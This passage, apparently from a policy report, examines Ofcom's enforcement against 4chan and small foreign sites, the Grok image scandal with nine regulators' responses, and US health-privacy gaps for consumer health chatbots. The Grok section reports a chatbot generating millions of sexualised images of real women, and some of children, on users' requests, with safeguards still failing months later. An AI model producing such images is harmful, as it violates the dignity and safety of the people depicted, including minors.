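The payment rate would probably be higher if Ofcom had started with larger companies. Griffiths explains that early enforcement concentrated on small, mostly overseas services that pose particular risks, and expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. The low rate therefore mostly reflects small foreign sites and is little guide to whether Facebook or TikTok would pay. It may also count some fines that were not yet due, since companies have at least 28 days to pay. Nobody outside Ofcom can compare the money collected with the cost of collecting it, because Ofcom has withheld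 its legal costs in the American case and has no estimate for its enforcement work as a whole.

Payment is also a poor measure of whether sites changed. According to a report from the political website Guido Fawkes, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), Dawes told the October committee that nine providers had not paid, four of the sites had geo-blocked the UK and three were still running as before. Guido Fawkes is hostile to Ofcom and confused the number of providers with the number of fines, but its count of nine non-payers agrees with Griffiths's letter. If the other figures are also right, more of these sites blocked UK users than carried on unchanged.

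### Why an unpaid fine cannot justify a block

Ofcom can ask a court to confirm the fine as a debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell any property the company has in Britain. If the company has no assets there, Ofcom must first find out who runs the service and where they keep their money, often with help from foreign police or private investigators. Some providers have registered in places that publish little about company owners, partly to make this harder. A court in the country where the money is held must then agree to recognise the British judgment.

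Ofcom can instead ask a British court for what the Act calls business disruption measures, which order internet providers to block a site or other companies to cut off its income from the UK. No British court or regulator can shut a site down worldwide. Because these measures are meant to protect people from ongoing harm, Ofcom can apply for them only while the service is still breaking the rules. An unpaid fine, which punishes past conduct, does not count as a continuing breach.

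| The provider's position | Can Ofcom collect the fine? | Can a British court order a block? |
|---|---|---|
| Assets in the UK | Yes, through British courts and bailiffs | Only if a serious breach continues |
| No UK assets, still in breach | Only with help abroad | Yes, in serious cases |
| No UK assets, now checks ages | Only with help abroad | No, if it now meets its duties |
| No UK assets, has geo-blocked the UK | Only with help abroad | No, while the geo-block works |

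This limit does little to protect 4chan, because Ofcom could ask a court to block the site for its continuing, open refusal to introduce the age checks. Byrne wrote in October that Ofcom might do so and that 4chan would accept a block. The reasoning was that Britain has a sovereign right to censor its own people but cannot make an American company help.

The limit matters more in the case of a pro-suicide forum. The forum geo-blocked most British users, and in July 2026 Ofcom said it could take no further legal action, even though people could still open the site with a VPN (Bennett, 2026, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*). The operators can also remove the geo-block at any time.

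Griffiths has asked Parliament to consider closing both gaps. One change would let courts order a block in advance, in case a site that has geo-blocked Britain comes back. Another would allow blocking for an unpaid fine alone. Ofcom would also like a lower threshold for urgent temporary orders and clearer authority for orders that extend to copies of a blocked site without a new hearing.

Blocking sites for non-payment would give foreign companies a reason to pay, but the new power would mainly affect providers that now obey the law, such as sites that have added age checks and want to keep their British visitors. A site that has already left Britain would lose nothing from a block. Blocking would also cut adults off from a lawful service because its owner owes money. The case for advance orders seems stronger, at least for a site as dangerous as the suicide forum, because they address a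 risk to users rather than a debt.

### Sites that complied and sites that left

Some foreign providers do change their services when Ofcom investigates. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for not having age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and announced the same day that the company had introduced the checks. These protect children whether or not the company pays the fines.

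Other sites have responded to Ofcom by blocking British users. In August 2026 Ofcom reported on a programme aimed at sites that host material about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and graphic violence. Seven had blocked access from Britain, two had introduced age checks and three had received warning letters after failing to engage (Howse, 2026, *Seven harmful-content sites block UK access following Ofcom scrutiny*). Because the Act is meant to protect people in Britain, blocking them counts as a success for Ofcom, except where users get around the block with a VPN.

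Departures seem less welcome when the site was harmless. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) lists a chilling effect on small, low-risk forums among critics' complaints, while the Act's supporters call its enforcement a paper tiger. Both complaints can be true. A volunteer who runs a hobby forum may close it or block British users for fear of a fine that Ofcom would never impose, while a company with legal advice knows that Ofcom would struggle to collect one.

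Open refusal seems rare. Byrne writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them Byrne's clients. Some of the rest may have ignored Ofcom without saying so, so the number doesn't measure compliance. Still, most American companies seem to prefer answering a British regulator to fighting it, even when it would have trouble collecting fines from them.

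### Large companies in British courts

In February 2026 Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X information notices, the same kind of legal demand that 4chan had ignored. It asked how many posts each company had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content. X called this the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and estimated the cost at millions of pounds.

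The three companies challenged the notices in London's High Court. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) lists five grounds for the challenge, including that Ofcom had exceeded its powers and had made up its mind in advance. The court rejected the challenge on 30 October. Meta said it was disappointed and called information-gathering on this scale unnecessary and disproportionate.

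These companies argued in British courts about what British law allows Ofcom to do, whereas 4chan asked a court in its own country to declare the Act unenforceable. The companies can hardly ignore a British court's orders while they do business in Britain. Ofcom can therefore enforce the Act against them, although they can use the courts to delay it and perhaps narrow it.

Meta has two more cases against Ofcom. One concerns the category in which Ofcom has placed its messaging service WhatsApp. The other concerns how Ofcom calculates fees and potential fines. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) describes this second case as potentially more significant than the October ruling. Ten percent of Meta's worldwide revenue is far more than the £7 million in fines that Ofcom has imposed in total so far.

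Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that Meta was engaging with the regulator "despite suing us three times" and that X had changed (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). According to Ofcom (2026), X has started to report to it every quarter on how the company handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content. Ofcom is also investigating X over its chatbot Grok. The quarterly reports make X easier to supervise, but they are not yet evidence that users see less of this material.

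An Ofcom report found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties took effect, according to the chair in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). The speakers had not yet checked that transcript. Small foreign sites that refuse to pay fines probably explain little of this result, because Cheshire estimates that more than 80% of British children aged 11 to 16 use social media, and the largest services belong to companies against which Ofcom can enforce the Act.

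### The American government's response

American courts already protect a company like 4chan, which has no assets abroad, from foreign fines. They cannot do the same for X or Meta, because European regulators can act against those companies' business in Europe. The US government has tried to help such companies by pressuring the governments that regulate them.

In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreign officials it considered responsible for censoring Americans. The dispute grew on 5 December, when the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission objected to X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. Later that month American trade officials threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies. The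 State Department also barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law, and four people from groups campaigning against online hate and disinformation.

These measures harm people and industries that had no part in the fine, which may be why governments worry about them more than about a lawsuit. They did not stop Ofcom from fining 4chan three months later or from opening a formal investigation into Meta in October 2026. It is much harder to tell whether they have made European regulators more cautious about the size or timing of other penalties.

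Members of Congress have also proposed changing the immunity rule that defeated 4chan's lawsuit. In October 2026, the GRANITE Act was before both the House and the Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act was before the House. Byrne, who campaigns for GRANITE, says either bill would remove the immunity of "foreign censors" and let the Americans they target sue them in federal court.

A company in 4chan's position could then get a ruling on whether Ofcom had violated its rights, without waiting for Ofcom to try to collect the fine. Other countries might respond by removing American agencies' immunity in their own courts. If an American court awarded damages, the company would have the same difficulty collecting abroad as Ofcom does, because Ofcom's money is in Britain and a British court would have to agree to help.

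## One chatbot, many regulators: the Grok image scandal

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, drew action from at least nine authorities in five weeks, whereas 4chan's dispute was with a single regulator. People had used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. The authorities relied on laws about platforms, privacy, child abuse images and unfair business practices. Lawmakers had written most of these before chatbots could edit photographs, and several of the laws covered only part of what Grok did.

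People can use Grok privately, through its own website and app, or publicly on the social network X, which belongs to the same group. On X, a user replies to someone's photo, mentions the @Grok account and types a request such as "put her in a bikini". The account posts the altered picture as a public reply. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to the standalone service in August 2025, and requests on X to undress people increased through December. On 29 December X launched a one-click picture editing feature.

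### The scale

Outside researchers produced the main estimates, mostly by using other AI models to sort samples of the pictures. For *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the subject, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 pictures that @Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them for content. Bouchaud then used Google's Gemini model to record whether each picture showed a person and, if so, the person's apparent age, gender and clothing. About 53% of the pictures showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, and 81% of these people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 pictures confirmed the proportions.

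Two per cent of the pictures showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young. Several teenagers posted photos of themselves with harmless requests ("depict me as a ballerina"), and other users then asked @Grok for sexual or degrading versions. In the cases Bouchaud describes, the chatbot complied.

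The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced in the 11 days after the launch. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up from the sample, the Center's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that the feature produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

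The estimate for children is much less precise than the overall one because it rests on 101 pictures. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and possible mistakes by the model that sorted the pictures add further uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats 23,000 as a minimum and calls all the images child sexual abuse material. The Center more cautiously presents the figure as an estimate of "sexualized images", a broader category than the legal one.

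The New York Times (2026) counted fewer, at least 1.8 million, or 41% of the posts it reviewed. It included only sexualised images of women and described its method as conservative. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a third count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one day in early January. That is about 110 a minute, compared with the Center's average of 190. The three counts are compatible because they used different definitions and periods, and it seems safe to put the total well above one million.

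Consent is harder to measure. The Center saw neither the requests nor the original photos, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its total may include people who asked for pictures of themselves. Bouchaud's separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok suggests that most users were not doing this. About 95% of the posts were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post. But only about a quarter of the posts asked for a picture, so the pattern among picture requests could differ somewhat.

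### Who acted, and with what powers

Governments started to respond within days of the launch, under very different laws.

| Authority | First formal step | Law | Main power | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | 2 January: notice giving X 72 hours to respond | Information Technology Act and 2021 platform rules | End X's protection from liability for users' posts | X removed about 3,500 posts and 600 accounts, according to Indian officials |
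| French prosecutors | 2 January: investigation of the deepfakes | Criminal law | Search premises, prosecute | Searched X's Paris office in February |
| Indonesia's digital ministry | 10 January: block on Grok | 2020 rules for online services | Block a service | Restored access on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | 11 January: block on Grok | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Block a service | Restored access, 23 January |
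| Ofcom | 12 January: investigation of X | Online Safety Act | Fine up to 10% of worldwide revenue; ask a court for a block | Open, but narrower since October |
| California's attorney general | 14 January: investigation of xAI | State laws on deepfake pornography, child abuse images and unfair competition | Sue for penalties and court orders | Sent a cease-and-desist letter, 16 January |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | 15 January: existing X inquiry extended to Grok | Federal private-sector privacy law | Publish findings and go to court, but not impose fines | Inquiry covers xAI as well as X |
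| European Commission | 26 January: investigation of X | Digital Services Act | Fine up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Open in December |
| Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | 3 February: investigation of X and xAI | Data protection law | Fine up to 4% of worldwide turnover | Investigation of both companies opened |

AI Forensics dates the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks to 12 January, but the two governments announced them over the preceding weekend. They could act fastest because a block does not require a finished case against the company, but the blocks also stopped people from using Grok for other purposes. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after X told them about new safeguards.

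India's threat was potentially more serious for X, because a platform that loses its protection can face lawsuits and prosecutions over what its users post. But that protection is a poor fit for Grok. The AI Forensics brief makes this point about European law, which treats a platform as a go-between that must remove users' illegal content when someone reports it. With Grok, X's sister company supplied the software that made the pictures, and an account run by the companies published them. xAI's terms still make users responsible for what Grok produces, and Musk said on 3 January that anyone using it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone uploading it.

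The European Commission is testing a different kind of duty. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it could substantially change those risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists both duties. The Commission therefore has to prove only that X failed to assess the risks or do enough to reduce them, not that each of several million pictures was illegal.

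X's own risk reports help the Commission's case. Vergnolle read the three annual reports that X has produced and found no assessment of Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X did acknowledge generative AI in general as a significant source of risk, according to AI Forensics, so it can say that it considered the subject. That would be a weak defence, because the Grok feature put an image editor under every photo on the network.

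A decision on Grok may still be far off, as the investigation was only ten months old in early December. The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements in a case against Meta that it opened in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now reply before any fine.

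### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

The Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services whose users can see each other's posts, and X falls into the last group. When @Grok replied to a post with an altered photo, other users could see it, so X had to assess the risk from such images, take proportionate steps to keep illegal intimate images and child sexual abuse material away from its users, and quickly take down any illegal content it learned about.

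Now suppose a man uploads a photo of a colleague to the standalone Grok app and gets back a nude picture of her. Nobody else is in the conversation, so no other user encounters the picture. If Grok made it without searching the web, it is not a search result either. The picture may count as pornography, in which case xAI has to check that the man is an adult. Once he passes that check, the Act requires nothing more of xAI unless other users can see the picture.

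Ofcom said on 3 February that it therefore could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks, which protect children from seeing pornography but don't protect the woman in the photo. Even the investigation of X is about how the pictures spread. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* notes that the offence of creating such images was not yet in force when Ofcom began that investigation.

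Since that offence took effect on 6 February, it has been a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent. Sexual images of children, real or not, were already illegal. Police can therefore pursue the man in the example, but a crime committed by users does not by itself give Ofcom power over the company that supplies the tool. Later in February, the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Ofcom's own new measures are meant to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading on platforms. In September, it told companies they had only weeks to adopt them (Ofcom, 2026).

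Data protection law fits the case better because it applies to the use of a person's photo whether a social network or a private chatbot handles it. The ICO could therefore investigate both X and xAI. Its inquiry covers how xAI developed Grok, how the companies deployed it, and whether they had safeguards against making harmful images from personal data.

Ofcom narrowed its investigation on 14 October. It had found that accounts without a completed age check could still see some pornography on X under specific conditions. X fixed the problem immediately, and Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had broken its duties to protect children from harmful but legal content, without reaching a decision. Ofcom will now concentrate on illegal content but could return to the other duties if new information appears, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

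The fix may have helped children, but Ofcom says the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that started the case. Nine months on, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding on the original complaint. It has to gather evidence, publish provisional findings and hear X's reply before it can impose sanctions. The delay has little to do with the difficulty of collecting fines from a company like 4chan, since X has a large business in Europe and has defended itself in British courts.

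### What X changed, and when

X made its changes much faster than any of these investigations could finish.

| Date | Official action | Change by X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's notice; French investigation | |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X | |
| 8 January | European Commission orders X to keep its Grok documents until the end of 2026 | |
| 9 January | | Only paying users can make or edit images with @Grok |
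| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens its case | |
| 14 January | California opens its case | Worldwide limit on editing photos of real people; geo-blocking of similar new images where they are illegal |
| 26 January – 3 February | European Commission and ICO open their cases | |

The January paywall reduced the number of people who could make the pictures, but paying customers still could. AI Forensics found that verified users, who mostly pay for their status, made 22% of @Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It accused X of charging for the capability instead of removing it.

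On 14 January, X went further and stopped the @Grok account worldwide from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also blocked the generation of such images from scratch, but only where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, noted that X had announced changes only to the account, not to the separate chatbot or the underlying model.

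In AI Forensics' samples of public pictures, the share showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the end of December to under 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall would lower that share only if paying users requested such pictures less often than other users, so a filter probably caused much of the drop. The share had already fallen by the day X announced its new limits, so X may have introduced some of the filtering earlier.

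Governments' role in causing these changes is much harder to establish. Each change followed official action by a few days, but it also followed newspaper investigations and calls for app stores to remove the apps. Everything happened within a fortnight and concerned the same global service, so no country offers a clean comparison. The formal investigations by the Commission and the ICO came too late to have caused the January changes, although X may have expected those investigations.

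The geo-blocking is the best evidence that law mattered, because X applied it according to which countries prohibited the images. The worldwide limit is more ambiguous because, like Yahoo!'s ban on Nazi memorabilia, it went beyond what any single country had required, and X might have imposed it to protect its reputation. X also concentrated on the pictures that were easiest for regulators to reach and most visible to the public, so it is hard to separate the effect of law from concern about reputation.

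Several later checks found gaps in the safeguards. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some pictures remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. AI Forensics could still get sexualised images of people from Grok on 20 January. It also analysed 2,000 conversations with the chatbot, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and passed suspected images of minors to French authorities.

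In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the images were still on the service. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026), which cites The New York Times. These findings show that the safeguards fail at least sometimes, but only repeating the January sampling would show whether they fail as often as before.

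### Whether Europe needed a new ban

The EU responded with a new prohibition as well as an investigation. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which applies to selling such a system, putting it into service and using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

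Many members of the European Parliament wanted the ban, but the Commission at first stressed existing law. European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* quoted a spokesman as saying in early January, "Compliance with EU law is not an option. It's an obligation." Parliament's lead negotiators left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

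Vergnolle argues for enforcing existing law. On this view, the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risk, because Grok was part of X's service or closely tied to it. A new prohibition does not help if the Commission won't enforce existing law, and child abuse images are the easiest case it will get, because hardly anyone disputes that they are illegal. If the Commission cannot secure real consequences here, companies will have little reason to fear it over disinformation or addictive design.

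Supporters of the ban were more concerned with software that no large platform hosts. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German non-profit, argues that the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such images spread. An EU directive on violence against women, which takes effect in 2027, similarly makes sexual deepfakes a crime only when someone makes them accessible to the public. Before the ban, the AI Act's only explicit rule on deepfakes required them to carry a label, which does not help someone whose classmates already know the picture is fake.

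Both arguments seem right about different services. The Digital Services Act applied in full when Grok posted pictures on X, but a decision was missing. In *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, Seck and Maier (2026) note that the Act will not cover standalone "nudification" sites if they are not platforms or search engines. The status of Grok's own website is disputed. AI Forensics thinks the Act does not currently cover it, while Vergnolle argues that X cannot leave connected services out of its risk assessments at will. The Commission could settle part of this disagreement in its decision on X.

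The new ban would also miss many of the pictures that caused the scandal. The drafts covered pictures showing intimate parts or sexual activity, and Seck and Maier observed that a realistic picture of a woman in a bikini does not necessarily show either. The final text uses the same two categories, so the ban may not have covered most of the millions of images in the estimates, however humiliating they were. A wider definition would cover more of them but could also affect ordinary fashion and swimwear pictures, unless the provider has a way to check consent.

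Consent is also difficult to check, because a chatbot cannot tell from a photo whether the person in it agreed. Seck and Maier warn that identity checks could endanger the privacy of sex workers and others. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that, in practice, the ban depends on whether the provider has adequate safeguards, such as filters on requests or systems that detect abuse. No filter stops everything, so authorities will have to decide how many failures to allow. The Commission published draft guidelines on the first day of the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

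The ban may require little change from ordinary AI companies. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Markéta Gregorová, an MEP who worked on the amendment, says that most providers already try to prevent these images. This is plausible, but it means the ban will mostly affect companies that have chosen not to, and some of those run small sites from outside the EU and have owners who are hard to identify.

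A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too short to judge a law. To help enforce the ban, the Commission first turned to an older law, the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* reports that it sent formal questions under that act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep the apps from users. As Equustek did with Google, the Commission is going after the large companies through which people find the sites, which suggests that it expects trouble reaching the sites themselves.

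## Health information given to a chatbot: the limits of US medical privacy law

Most health chatbots fall outside the main American medical privacy law because it covers only certain kinds of organisation, and the companies that run chatbots are usually not among them. This differs from the gap in Britain's online safety law, which did not cover some of the pictures Grok made because they were made in private chats, where no other user could see them.

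Suppose a woman in Seattle has a blood test that points to diabetes. The hospital must keep the result confidential. If she downloads it and asks a chatbot what it means, the chatbot's owner also holds the result but does not have the same duties as the hospital. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). IAPP's *The health AI agent rush* counts five health products that technology companies launched between January and March 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, Amazon's Health AI, Microsoft's Copilot Health and Perplexity Health.

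### Whom HIPAA covers

Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996 to help people keep their insurance between jobs, standardise electronic billing and fight fraud. Privacy was a secondary aim, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining HIPAA*.

This origin still shows in which organisations must comply. *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists health plans, such as insurers and Medicare, and clearing houses, which convert health data into standard formats. It also lists doctors, clinics, pharmacies and other providers, but only if they send information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. A doctor who takes only cash may therefore fall outside the law. Contractors that handle patient data for these organisations are known as business associates, and must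 sign a contract that binds them to HIPAA's rules. CMS's *Are You a Covered Entity?* gives the example of a company that processes claims for a health plan. Other organisations do not have to comply, even if they hold sensitive health information.

OpenAI is neither a covered entity nor a business associate under HIPAA when it offers ChatGPT Health to the public, as JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* explains. According to its help page *Health in ChatGPT*, the company also sells hospitals and clinicians separate versions of ChatGPT that support HIPAA compliance. Consumers don't get the contract that hospitals get, which MedCity News (2026) notes would be meaningless for them because HIPAA does not regulate individuals who share their own information. HIPAA can therefore apply when a doctor enters a blood test result into ChatGPT but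 not when the patient enters the same result.

HIPAA can apply if a clinic supplies the chatbot to its patients. Amazon first offered Health AI to members of One Medical, the chain of clinics it owns, so that version may well be covered.

HIPAA also gives patients a right to their records. Under HHS guidance, a hospital generally must send a patient's electronic records to the app she chooses, and it may not refuse because the app stores data unencrypted or will share it for research. HIPAA does not protect the app's copy, and the hospital is not liable for what happens to it. When HHS finalised rules in 2020 to make such transfers easier, the head of the American Medical Association warned that they would "jeopardize patient privacy", according to *New Rule Promotes Patient Access But Raises Privacy Concern* (2020) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group.

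A new HHS rule will halve the deadline for giving patients access to their records, from 30 days to 15, and make transfers to personal health apps free, according to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. HHS took almost six years to finish the rule, as Alder (2026) notes in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, so the proposal predates ChatGPT. Patients will find it easier to move their records, but the companies that receive them will still be outside HIPAA.

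### The Federal Trade Commission and GoodRx

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, covers part of this gap. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and breaking a published privacy promise can count as deception.

The FTC also has a rule specifically for health records outside HIPAA, the Health Breach Notification Rule. Congress told the agency to write it in 2009 because companies that weren't subject to HIPAA's privacy and security requirements were collecting health information. The rule requires a company that keeps personal health records to tell the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the media about a breach.

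The FTC did not use the rule for more than a decade. Its *Statement of the Commission On Breaches by Health Apps* (2021) then interpreted two terms in ways that broadened the rule. A "personal health record" must be able to draw on several sources, and the FTC counted an app that combines users' own entries with fitness tracker data. The FTC also counted an app's own disclosure of health information without the user's permission as a "breach of security". On this reading, a company that gives users' diagnoses to an advertiser without their permission has the same duty to notify them as a company whose records are hacked.

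The FTC brought its first case under the rule in early 2023, against GoodRx, which offers prescription drug discounts and online medical appointments. According to the FTC, GoodRx had promised since at least 2017 never to share health information with advertisers, but tracking software on its site and app sent details of users' medicines and conditions to companies such as Facebook and Google. GoodRx also uploaded to Facebook the contact details of people who had bought particular drugs, so that it could show them health advertisements. The FTC treated the broken promise as deception and the failure to tell users about the sharing as a breach of the notification rule.

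GoodRx disputed that the rule applied to it, Compliance Week reported, but settled. It paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps*, and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. The ban probably matters more than the penalty because it stops the conduct, but it came about six years after the first promise, and advertisers had already used the data.

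Because GoodRx settled, no court ruled on whether the FTC had interpreted its rule correctly. In 2024 the FTC wrote that interpretation into the rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024) concludes that the rule now covers most health and wellness apps and almost any disclosure that users did not authorise. In a statement published by the FTC, one commissioner objected that the rule's definition of a health care provider covers far more apps than Congress intended. A company with more to lose than GoodRx could raise that argument in court, and a court might accept it.

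In September 2026 the FTC unanimously withdrew its 2021 policy statement. Health apps must still notify customers after a breach because the 2024 rule remains in force, though the headline of Johnson's (2026) news report, *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*, could suggest otherwise. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives the existence of that rule as one reason for the withdrawal.

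The FTC is also still bringing cases. In July 2026, the agency and several states sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that it shared patients' health data with advertisers and misled customers. The company called the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*).

### State laws that follow the data

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, protects information linked to a person's physical or mental health, whatever industry the company holding it is in. It applies to companies that do business in the state or aim products at people there. A company needs consent to collect or share this information beyond what it needs for the service the person requested, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. It must also delete the information on request. The state's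 attorney general can sue, and so can individuals who have suffered a loss. Records that HIPAA already protects are exempt.

Nevada has a similar law, but it does not let individuals sue. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) acknowledges that some of what users provide may be "Consumer Health Data" under both laws.

Unusually, Washington's law also covers health information that a company infers from other data, such as a pregnancy a shop deduces from someone's purchases. EPIC's *A Health Privacy Check-Up* argues that browsing and shopping records can reveal illnesses, yet HIPAA and nearly all general state privacy laws do not protect those records.

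### The same blood test in four places

The woman's result is the same in each row of the table. In the last row, a user in the EU uploads an identical result.

| Who holds the result | Law | Main duties | Regulator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seattle hospital | HIPAA | Limit use and sharing, keep it secure, report breaches, give the patient a copy | HHS Office for Civil Rights | Complaint to HHS, which can impose penalties; no right to sue under HIPAA |
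| A general chatbot, after she uploads it | FTC Act; Washington's health data law | Keep privacy promises; get consent for uses beyond the service; delete on request | FTC; state attorney general | FTC or state action; her own lawsuit under Washington law |
| ChatGPT Health, after she links her records | The same, and very probably the FTC's breach rule | The same, and notify her of breaches and unauthorised sharing | The same | The same, with civil penalties for failing to notify |
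| A general chatbot, after a user in the EU uploads it | GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Have a legal ground for using health data, usually explicit consent; allow access and deletion | National data protection authority | Fines and orders; compensation through the courts |

The breach rule fits ChatGPT Health well because the service combines hospital records, data from Apple's Health app and what users type. It is less clear whether the rule applies to one file in a general chatbot. If the woman lived in a state with neither a health data law nor a general privacy law, she would depend mainly on the FTC and the company's promises.

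In January 2026 Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at EPIC, said that ChatGPT was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). In July OpenAI promised not to train its models on linked medical records, or on conversations that used them, whatever settings a user had chosen. Under its privacy notice of 19 November, the promise covers only the records. OpenAI may now use the conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. Its stated aim is to make ChatGPT a better health assistant.

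The difference matters because a conversation about a blood test normally repeats the result. If the woman asks whether her blood sugar is too high, the answer may contain the figure OpenAI has promised not to take from her records. She can prevent this by turning off model improvement, but she has to know that the terms changed.

Geoghegan was therefore right about the promise, but the claim that nothing else binds OpenAI is too broad. The FTC could act if OpenAI misled users about the change, and a Washington user could argue that training a model goes beyond the service she asked for and needs her consent.

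The company b.well, which connects ChatGPT Health to medical records, disputes that patients lose out. In *The Higher Floor*, it accepts that HIPAA no longer covers the data but argues that protection need not be weak. In *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions*, it points out that HIPAA does not give people a broad right to delete data they have uploaded to a consumer service, whereas newer state laws can. b.well has an obvious interest in this argument, but its point about deletion has merit. OpenAI deletes linked records within 30 days after a user disconnects them, while hospitals usually have to keep theirs for years. Washington residents can also sue under their state's law, whereas HIPAA gives individuals no right to sue.

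### Where companies offer health chatbots

OpenAI first opened ChatGPT Health to a small group in January 2026 and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*). Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributed the exclusion to local regulations that require additional compliance work. Euronews (2026) described the excluded places as having stronger rules on health and data.

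The full launch in July was for American users only, and OpenAI's announcement gave no reason. European law probably explains part of this, but not why the launch also left out countries such as Canada and India. A more practical reason is that the service links to American hospital systems, and American patients have a legal right to send their records to an app. Even in January, OpenAI limited the medical record links to the United States.

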